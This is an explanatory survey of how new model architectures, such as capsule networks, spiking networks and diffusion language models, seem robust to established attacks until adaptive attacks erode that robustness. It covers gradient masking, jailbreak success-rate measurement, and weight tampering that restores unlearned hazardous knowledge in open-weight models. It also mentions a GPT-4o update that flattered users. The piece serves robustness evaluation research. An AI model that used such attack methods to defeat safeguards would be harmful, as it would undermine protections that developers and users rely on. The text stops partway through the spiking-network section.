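# Incidental robustness of new model architectures and how quickly attackers erode it

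## What does it mean for a model to resist attacks by accident?

Incidental robustness is resistance to attack that a machine-learning model gets from its architecture, even though the designers chose that architecture for another reason, usually speed or accuracy. Architecture means the structure of a model's computation, as distinct from its training data and training method. Researchers keep finding this resistance because attackers develop their methods on whatever architecture is common at the time.

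The usual sequence begins when researchers test a new architecture with established attacks that were developed on earlier architectures and are applied unchanged. These attacks do badly, and a paper reports that the new design is more robust. Then someone works out how the design differs and writes an attack to suit it (an adaptive attack), which removes much of the resistance.

Capsule networks are a clear example. These are image classifiers in which small groups of units vote on what an image shows, and a repeated routing step decides how much each vote counts. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, ran a standard attack on a capsule network and on a comparable convolutional network, the ordinary kind of image classifier. The convolutional network got none of the attacked images right, while the capsule network got 17.3% right. The researchers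 then aimed the attack at the votes, which took the routing step out of the calculation, and the capsule network's accuracy fell to 4.83%.

The same thing has since happened with language models. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. These models resisted attacks designed for autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. But the team got past this resistance with a simple attack of its own.

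The resistance that remains after the adaptive attack is what matters for safety. Measuring it correctly depends on what counts as an attack, what the attacker has access to, and which two figures are compared.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and weight edits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The term dates from around 2014, according to Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, though researchers were already fooling spam filters with doctored e-mails in 2004. Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

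$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label, and $\epsilon$ is the limit. The subscript $p$ fixes how one measures the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, no single pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$ the limit applies to ordinary Euclidean distance, so many tiny changes can fit inside it, and with $p=0$ it applies to the number of altered pixels. On one of their datasets Gu and colleagues let each pixel move by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight brightness levels out of 255.

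Attackers usually tackle this problem with the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. The attacker takes a step that way, pulls the image back inside the limit if necessary, and repeats. This finds a large loss, but not necessarily the largest. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define worst-case robustness as the largest loss averaged over the data, but note that this average usually can't be computed exactly. Every measured figure therefore depends on which attack the tester ran.

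A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. There is normally no $\epsilon$ limiting the change, so the attacker can rewrite the whole request. There is also no correct label to check the reply against, so someone has to judge whether the attack worked.

In a weight edit, the attacker directly changes the model's stored parameters, its weights, rather than its input, to alter a behaviour or a fact without ordinary retraining. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats weight changes as one kind of model tampering, a category that also includes changes to a model's internal activations while it runs. Fine-tuning, further training on a small set of new examples, belongs to the same category. Architecture can plausibly hinder an edit too, because anyone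 who writes an editing method has to assume something about where in the model a fact or a behaviour sits.

### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes a range of grey-box attacks, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

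An attacker without access to the target can build an attack on a substitute model and try it on the target. Such attacks sometimes transfer between very different kinds of classifier. Serban and colleagues describe inputs designed to cause errors in deep networks that also cause errors in kernel methods. So when attacks from an older architecture fail to transfer to a new one, the new architecture may appear to be protecting the model.

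An attack's failure to transfer from an old architecture to a new one is weak evidence that the new architecture blocked it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports transfers between an ordinary and a robust version of the same convolutional network, ResNet-50. A standard attack built on the ordinary version succeeded against that version every time, but against the robust version only 0.4% of the time. When built on the robust version, the attack succeeded against the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Both versions had the same architecture, so it can't explain the failures. Anyone who wants to credit a new architecture with blocking transfer should first check how well the same attacks transfer between two models of the old one.

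White-box tests tell one more. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so resistance to the first implies resistance to the second, as Carlini and colleagues note, and not the other way round. (When a black-box attack nevertheless does better, the usual suspect is gradient masking, a condition in which a model's gradients mislead or vanish although adversarial examples exist.)

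But an attack with full access to the model isn't necessarily adaptive. The capsule network's 17.3% came from a white-box attack that didn't take account of the routing step. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned existing attacks on existing targets, and that any change to the architecture is likely to affect how well they work. On this view, a poor result for an established attack on a new design is roughly what we should expect, whether or not the design is any safer.

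### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The standard measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack can only lower it. If a tester runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the attack that damages it most. Averaging each attack over the whole dataset can hide that different attacks break different inputs.

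The standard measure for language models is attack success rate, the share of attempts on a stated test set that a stated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often measure different things under the same name, which makes them hard to compare.

Part of the trouble is the number of tries. Most papers report the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered, and they differ in how many tries each request gets. If one try works with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent tries works with probability

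$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 0.98. The 392 comes from a paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. That paper gave its own method 392 tries per request and the rival method one, and concluded that its own was more effective.

The test set can mislead too. In one large evaluation, models complied with between 31% and 52% of supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Many of those requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to the model that had complied with 31%, and counted a request as met if any of fifty replies complied. By that measure, the model met 83% of the requests. Their judge and sampling settings also differed from the original ones, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

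Measured robustness also depends on the judge, which is often another language model. Suppose two systems each comply with half of a set of harmful requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one system and to count failed attacks as successes on the other, it can score them at 46% and 60%. This is a particular worry for new architectures because their replies may look different from those used to check the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges frequently mistook one model's distinctive way of replying safely for compliance.

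### Incidental, designed and certified robustness

A designed defence is one that a developer adds to stop attacks. The best-known example for classifiers is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The developer can also state a threat model, which sets out the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker the defence should withstand. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating one, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

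Designing a defence deliberately doesn't guarantee that it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although the rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero. Incidental robustness arguably starts from a worse position because nobody said beforehand what the architecture was supposed to withstand, so there is no claim to test until somebody writes one after seeing the results.

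Certified robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within a given set changes the model's prediction, so within that set it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because an attack is only a search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when the search fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed something.

The most widely used method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability $p_A$ above one half, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change it, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the guaranteed radius is about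 0.64. In practice $p_A$ has to be estimated from a sample, so the guarantee can fail, but the user chooses the maximum probability of failure. *Robust Privacy* (2026) contrasts this with deterministic certificates, which use conservative bounds on the network's possible outputs.

Certificates take a lot of computation and usually prove only modest robustness. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation needed to certify 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard dataset, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, with up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a method that, at a radius of 2.0, certifies 24.8% of ImageNet images and 12.5% of those in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures. The same paper calls certificates pessimistic by design, since a model may well be robust where the proof fails.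 A certificate also covers only the inputs for which someone has run the proof. It requires a defined set of perturbations, which is hard to specify for jailbreaks because the attacker may rewrite the entire input.

### Share of resistance lost

To compare cases as unlike as capsule networks and diffusion language models, one needs a common measure of how much an adaptive attack takes away. Let $R$ be resistance: robust accuracy for a classifier, and one minus attack success rate for a language model. Then

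$$\text{share of resistance lost} = \frac{R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}}$$

where $R_{\text{old}}$ is resistance to the established attack and $R_{\text{new}}$ is resistance to the adaptive one. To take an invented example, suppose an established jailbreak works on 10% of requests and an adaptive one on 70%. Resistance falls from 0.90 to 0.30, and the share lost is 0.60/0.90, or two thirds. For the capsule network the sum is (17.3 − 4.83)/17.3, which is about 72%.

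The calculation is valid only if both figures come from the same model, test set and judge, with the same number of tries per request. Even then, the judge may make different errors on the two attacks, because some jailbreaks produce garbled replies that judges tend to score as successes. A baseline measured without an attack can't replace $R_{\text{old}}$. If a model refuses 95% of plain harmful requests and 30% of them under a new attack, the drop shows that the new attack works but not whether the model ever resisted the old ones.

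The share lost also doesn't show the starting level. A fall from 0.10 to 0.03 is a loss of 70%, much like the capsule network's, but the model had little robustness to begin with. The formula also leaves out the older architecture's score. In the capsule case that score was zero, so the remaining 4.83 points were still a slight advantage. If the convolutional network had kept 5%, there would have been no advantage. Provided that the scoring is sound, the share lost is a minimum, because an adaptive attack is a search and can miss attacks that would succeed.

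### Why open weights matter

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers of closed models can protect them with filters, account checks and monitoring. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the weights can trivially switch off such external safeguards.

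The attacker then has white-box access and as many attempts as the hardware allows. No provider counts the failed tries or closes the account, so the $K$ in the formula above can grow until even a small $p$ is enough. The attacker can also edit the weights or fine-tune the model, and resistance to hostile inputs is a poor guide to resistance to such tampering. Che and colleagues tested a model trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology. Its score on a multiple-choice test had dropped from 0.70 to 0.26, close to guessing. The best of five input attacks raised the score only to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly calls for developers to assess the full range of variants that others might make from a released model.

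Developers also can't take back an open-weight model once they have released it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users too much, and returned to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not roll back. Developers can publish a corrected version of such a model, but they can't make anyone use it, and the old copies keep working.

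Resistance from architecture looks attractive as a safeguard for open weights because changing a model's architecture generally takes a good deal of retraining, whereas a user can delete a filter in a moment. But an attacker with a working adaptive attack doesn't need to change the architecture, and any attack found after release will work on every copy already downloaded.

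## Why do established attacks fail on a new architecture at first?

Six causes recur when an established attack fails on a new architecture: gradients that vanish or mislead (gradient masking), an attack objective that assumes one order of computation, perturbations that don't transfer between dissimilar models, weight edits that miss the relevant parameters, differences in training, and judges that misclassify the new model's replies. A tester can usually tell them apart by changing one part of the test and checking whether the resistance disappears. Gradient masking has been documented the longest, and its clearest case dates from 2017.

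### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (March 2017), Nayebi and Ganguli presented image classifiers that seemed almost immune to adversarial examples. Parts of a biological neuron behave like switches that sit well below or well above their threshold, so small disturbances do not easily add up to a large one. Nayebi and Ganguli tried to reproduce this behaviour in artificial units.

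A unit in a simple network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $z$ and passes it through an activation function, such as the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

The sigmoid climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Its slope $\sigma'$ peaks at 1/4, when $z=0$. Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of these slopes over all the units, which pushed the units onto the flat parts. A unit there is called saturated. (Strictly speaking this is a training method, and they meant it as a defence, so the resistance was neither architectural nor incidental. But attacks can fail in the same way on designs that nobody meant as defences.)

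They tested the networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the fast gradient sign method. This attack takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary sigmoid network got 0% of the attacked images right. An adversarially trained network got 81.71% right and the saturated one 94.43%, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Longer attacks often failed too. In one case, 30 million steps weren't enough to make the saturated network give the wrong answer. Nayebi and Ganguli attributed this to flatness, meaning that the pixels could change a lot with hardly any change in the network's output.

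However, flatness also degrades the gradient. The gradient for a pixel is a sum of products, and each product contains one slope for each layer of units between the pixel and the output. If the slopes are tiny, the products are even smaller.

A single unit with $z = 20$ has an output of 0.999999998 and a slope of about $2.1\times10^{-9}$. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent an output that close to 1, so the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and calculates the slope as $1\times(1-1)=0$. Without the rounding, the small slope should work as well as a large one, because the attack uses only the sign. If the slope is rounded to zero along every path from a pixel, the pixel's gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the pixel.

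If we halve $z$ before applying the sigmoid, the output becomes 0.99995, which is hardly different. The slope, including the factor of one half, becomes about $2.3\times10^{-5}$. This is some 11,000 times larger than before, and the computer can easily store it.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, used essentially this trick in a reply dated 6 April. They trained saturated networks and found that more than 98.2% of the gradient elements in the sigmoid network were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. The remaining elements were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero, so the attack left the image unchanged. They then scaled down the inputs to the sigmoids, only when calculating the gradient, and tested the resulting images on the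 unmodified saturated network.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Under the original attack | After stabilising the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sigmoid | 98% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Saturated, sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary, ReLU | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Saturated, ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

ReLU is another activation function, which outputs zero for negative $z$ and $z$ itself otherwise. In the ReLU network, the problem was in the last layer, and scaling down that layer's activations was enough to fix it. The sigmoid network lost 98% of its resistance, and the ReLU network lost 91%.

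Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They also tested only the one-step attack. Nayebi and Ganguli had reported that the image kept changing during their 30-million-step run, so gradients of exactly zero can't fully explain that result, although gradients made up mostly of rounding error would be consistent with it. The reply also weakens the original paper's second explanation, that weight distributions with a sharp peak and long tails protect even a linear classifier. The networks in the reply had similar weight distributions and still fell to 1.7% and 8.4%.

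### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that the problem was common. They examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on bad gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

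"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, as distinct from masking that a model learns in training. The paper described three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the model uses random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a model feeds its output back in many times, which makes it in effect a very deep network.

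An attacker can get a useful gradient without changing the model. If the gradient is shattered, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of the operation that causes the problem when calculating the gradient. If the model is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. If the model contains a long loop, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable to avoid differentiating through the loop.

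A new architecture can obstruct attacks even if its designers didn't intend it to. Spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses as biological neurons do, have no useful derivative at the moment of firing, so developers train them with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that testers commonly reuse the training surrogate for the attack, which can make the attack ineffective. In its evaluation, several surrogates are tried on each input until one works.

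*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that SEW-ResNet, an undefended spiking design, did about as well under attack as several defences, while the related Spiking-ResNet did not. The paper links the difference to zeros in the gradient, which made up 29% to 38% of the values in some operations. The overall size of the gradient looked normal, so a tester who checked only for vanishing or exploding gradients would have missed the zeros.

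Masking can also arise in the last step of an otherwise ordinary classifier, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out. A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

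where $y$ is the correct class. When $p_y$ is almost 1, every term is almost zero. A developer could multiply all the scores by 1,000 and get exactly this effect without changing a single decision. The rescaled classifier has the same adversarial examples as before, but the attack can't find them. Croce and Hein replaced the loss with a ratio of differences between scores, in which any such factor cancels. On one published classifier, an attack with the usual loss left 79.67% accuracy, and an attack with the new loss left 41.16%.

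A tester can identify gradient masking by changing how the gradient is calculated while keeping the model's decisions the same. If robust accuracy then collapses, the earlier figure reflected how the gradient was calculated rather than how robust the model is.

### Objectives that assume an order of computation

An attack can also fail despite good gradients, because the loss it maximises is a poor proxy for the attacker's goal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even an ideal optimiser could maximise the loss without fooling the model.

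Attacks on autoregressive language models commonly target the opening of the reply, assuming that a model that starts by agreeing will continue to comply. This is plausible for a model that writes from left to right, but much less plausible for a diffusion language model, which can fill in later words first. Relying on this assumption can weaken attacks even on autoregressive models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes work by Geisler and colleagues that replaced this objective with one that accounts for the model's whole distribution of replies. Attack success doubled on Llama 3 and rose from 2% to 50% on a defended model.

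The attack's objective is probably a poor fit for the new architecture if the attack achieves it but still doesn't get what the attacker wanted. When masked gradients are the problem, the loss typically doesn't improve much.

### Perturbations and edits that miss their target

If perturbations built on a substitute model fail but a direct white-box attack succeeds, the new model is as easy to fool as earlier ones, and the substitute was a poor match for it. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a substitute as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data, and note that perturbations that fool several substitutes transfer better.

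Weight edits can fail in a similar way. A model with a new architecture may store a fact or behaviour somewhere other than where the editing method assumes, or in several places at once, so the edit is incomplete. A behaviour that survives the usual edit but changes when other parameters are also edited is a sign of this.

### Training and judges

New architectures tend to come with new training data, longer training or different augmentation, and these may explain a gap in robustness that seems to come from the architecture. This is a recurring difficulty in comparisons between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Researchers can check by training the old architecture with the new recipe. If the gap closes, the architecture wasn't responsible for it.

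Training settings alone can mask gradients. Talluri cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, does so at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. Some developers train spiking networks with "local" learning rules, which pass errors backwards through random matrices instead of the network's real weights. According to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025), standard gradient attacks may overestimate how robust such networks are. It would be a mistake to credit the spiking architecture for robustness that appears only because of the learning rule.

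Judges matter mainly for language models. Nasr and colleagues, who tested twelve defences, checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring, which guards against counting too many successes. With a new architecture, counting too few is arguably more worrying, because the model gets credit for refusals it never made. Detecting this error requires reading a sample of the attacks scored as failures, for both the old and the new model, and comparing how often the judge was wrong.

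### Checks that separate a failed attack from a robust model

Some checks don't require knowing why the attack failed. The simplest is to allow larger perturbations. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy must fall to zero. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a limit of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any image plain grey, and a model can only guess what a grey image originally showed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an attack on ResNet-20, an ordinary convolutional network, that still left 16% accuracy when each pixel could take any value. No model can be robust to that, so the attack must have been at fault. The researchers reworked another attack to get around the masking.

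A jailbreak has no perturbation limit $\epsilon$ to enlarge. The nearest equivalent is to give the attacker more computing power, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a few days of GPU time shouldn't count as a real barrier.

Another check is to run an attack that uses no gradients, such as a random search that only looks at the model's outputs. If it finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with k-winners-take-all, an activation function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input switches many units on or off, which its designers intended to defeat gradient-based attacks. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 79.28%, 39.99% and 32.34% with their three gradient-based attacks, and 20.44% with a random search. The first figure equals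 the accuracy on clean images, so that attack had no effect. Gradient-free attacks do badly against models with random components, so their failure on such a model is weak evidence of robustness.

Transfer attacks are a weak test on their own but a good check on a white-box result. The tester builds adversarial examples on a version of the model without the new component, then tries them on the full model. If these examples fool the full model more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack needs improvement.

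Attacking the same model without the supposed protection also helps. If the attack fails there too, something other than the new component is stopping it. If it succeeds, the tester has a baseline for comparison. Such a baseline was decisive in a study of a defence that adds random noise inside the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarially robust ResNet-50 with and without the noise. Under a standard attack, the plain version kept 65.44% accuracy and a noisy version 70.26%, an apparent gain of almost five points. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy version kept only 62.70%, which showed that the noise had made the network slightly easier to attack.

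That defence had passed all five of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. The signs are:

- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones;
- unlimited perturbations don't always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

A model that shows any of these signs of gradient masking needs a better attack. Athalye and colleagues had said that the list might not catch every case, so a model could mask its gradients without showing any of them, but later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that masking wasn't the main cause. It is more convincing to work out why the old attack failed, build a new one around that explanation, and find that the new one also fails.

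### Why a fixed test suite can't settle the matter

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to try to take the tester's judgement out of testing. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with the ratio loss. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and the fourth is a random search. Using different attacks matters because one classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under one of these attacks and 0% under another.

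The AutoAttack suite was a clear improvement on the evaluations in most papers. On 49 defended classifiers without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. It remains the default, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which claims that robustness emerges from a new way of training networks, describes it as the standard tool.

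A fixed suite contains only established attacks, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues give a good reason to test further. They broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. Evaluators had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

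Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high AutoAttack score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the suite can't distinguish between them. They also object to testing at a single perturbation size. When they varied the size on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. Their alternative measures robust accuracy over a range of sizes and compares each set of attacks with the best result from a large pool. More computing time brings the estimate closer to that best result. The comparison shows how far a test falls short of the best attacks in the pool, but the pool can't include attacks that nobody has written yet, and those are usually the ones that matter for a new architecture.

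Talluri collects further examples from image classification. An attack designed for a subtler form of masking, in which one part of the loss dominates another, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, appeared robust until researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs.

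Language models don't even have a dependable suite of standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable, because text is made of discrete tokens and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a new kind of language model than for an image classifier. When Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against instructions hidden in material that a model reads, existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

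Adaptive attacks may no longer need a human expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without help. Talluri reports that the best agent broke 75% of simplified, contest-style defences but only 13% of those in real research code, while another model broke 21% of the defences in research code. Those agents date from 2025, so current ones can probably break more.

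## Did unusual image classifiers keep their resistance?

Unusual image classifiers mostly lost their resistance. Capsule networks, spiking networks and a classifier named "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" all did well in early tests, but much worse once researchers adapted their attacks to each design. Each kept a little resistance, though it's often unclear whether the design was the reason. Researchers had argued from biology or human vision that all three designs should be robust.

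### Capsule networks

A convolutional network is good at detecting that an image contains an eye or a wheel, but it often loses information about how the parts fit together. Capsule networks are designed to keep this information. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and angle.

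Each low-level capsule $i$, with output $u_i$, makes a prediction for each high-level capsule $j$ by multiplying its output by a learned matrix, $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$. These predictions are the votes. The high-level capsule then combines them:

$$v_j = g\Big(\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}\Big)$$

Here $g$ squashes the vector's length to below 1, and $c_{ij}$ is the weight of each vote. In routing by agreement, the network computes $v_j$, raises the weights of the votes that point the same way, and repeats this a few times. If a wheel and a windscreen both imply a car in the same place, their votes reinforce each other.

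This might help because a small perturbation could corrupt a few parts, but making many parts agree on the same wrong object seems harder. According to Gu and colleagues, researchers tried capsules against adversarial examples because the design is closer to biology, and Hinton's group in 2018 and Hahn's group in 2019 reported that capsule networks resisted white-box attacks better than comparable convolutional networks.

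Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained capsule and convolutional networks to nearly equal accuracy (88.21% and 88.22% on CIFAR-10) and measured how large a perturbation four existing attacks needed to fool each network. The capsule network was more robust on handwritten digits, where all four attacks needed larger perturbations than they did against the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, three of the four needed smaller ones.

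The results on the other two datasets, of clothing and house numbers, depended on the attack. DeepFool, which follows the gradient, needed perturbations almost twice as large for the capsule network as for the comparison network. The boundary attack, a random walk that uses no gradients, needed smaller perturbations for the capsule network. This is roughly what one would expect if capsules interfere with gradients. But the Carlini-Wagner attack also uses gradients and did not need larger perturbations for the capsule network, possibly because Michels and colleagues applied it to the outputs after undoing their compression into probabilities.

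Gu and colleagues then built the vote attack, which cut the capsule network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 17.3% to 4.83%. Before building it, they looked at how the standard attack changed the votes. On clean images, most votes pointed in roughly the same direction as the output capsule for the correct class. On attacked images, most were nearly perpendicular to it and so had almost no effect. The standard attack was therefore already changing the votes, but it had to reach them through the routing step, which Gu and colleagues suspected was degrading the gradient.

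The attack averages the votes, squashes the result and computes the loss from it, so the gradient never passes through the routing step. The finished image then goes through the full network, including routing. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this change reduced robust accuracy from 34.82% to 8.11%, a relative drop of 77%. The gain depended on the underlying attack method. With DeepFool, the same change only reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.55% to 20.83%.

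The convolutional network scored 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% on SVHN, so the capsule network still did better. Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust, because it had more parameters and because they expected better attacks to lower its score further. Their results with adversarial training support this caution. After such training, the convolutional network scored 43.91% on CIFAR-10 and the capsule network scored 43.65% under the vote attack. On SVHN, the capsule network scored lower, with 30.44% against 36.05%. When the researchers included the vote attack in the training, its score there rose to 34.92%, which was still slightly lower than the convolutional network's.

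Capsule networks also seemed better at detecting attacks. They usually contain a decoder that redraws the input from the winning capsule, and a detector can flag any image that the decoder redraws badly. Gu and colleagues combined the vote attack with a step that keeps the redrawn image close to the input. On the clothing dataset, the share of attacks that fooled the network and escaped detection rose from 78.2% to 86.1%. For two convolutional networks with decoders, the share under the equivalent attack was 92.1% and 81.2%, so the capsule network wasn't clearly better at detection either.

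The most favourable later evidence comes from *RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023), which compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with a ResNet-20. Under the standard multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, DeepCaps kept 37.49% accuracy and the ResNet 1.41%. However, the attack could change each pixel by only 0.005, little more than one brightness level out of 255 and about a sixth of the limit Gu and colleagues used. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.05, the ResNet did better, keeping 86.78% accuracy compared with 1.20% for DeepCaps.

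Marchisio and colleagues also cut the routing to a single pass, which in effect removes it. The Carlini-Wagner attack then needed a larger perturbation on CIFAR-10 (0.46 rather than 0.34), so the network was apparently more robust without routing. They concluded that routing contributes little and that the benefit comes from learning features as capsules.

Under the multi-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell faster without routing, which is the opposite of the Carlini-Wagner result. Since routing helped against one gradient attack and hurt against the other, it probably doesn't add much real robustness. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that routing is what protects the network, but they fit reasonably well with the suspicion that it interferes with gradients.

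It doesn't explain why DeepCaps without routing still beat an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth, which the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled with a perturbation of 0.23. Capsules may have a real advantage, but the attack ran for at most five iterations on CIFAR-10, very few for a method that searches for the smallest perturbation, and Marchisio and colleagues didn't try the vote attack.

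### Spiking networks

Spiking networks, whose units send pulses, are attractive mainly because they use little energy. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) cite 102 millijoules to classify one CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 1,035 for a conventional network.

Each neuron has a membrane potential $V$, a running total of its weighted inputs that leaks away over time. When $V$ reaches a threshold $\vartheta$, the neuron fires and the potential drops back:

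$$O = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V \ge \vartheta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In most of the tests below, the network receives the same image at each of several time steps (often four or eight), and its neurons turn the image into spikes.

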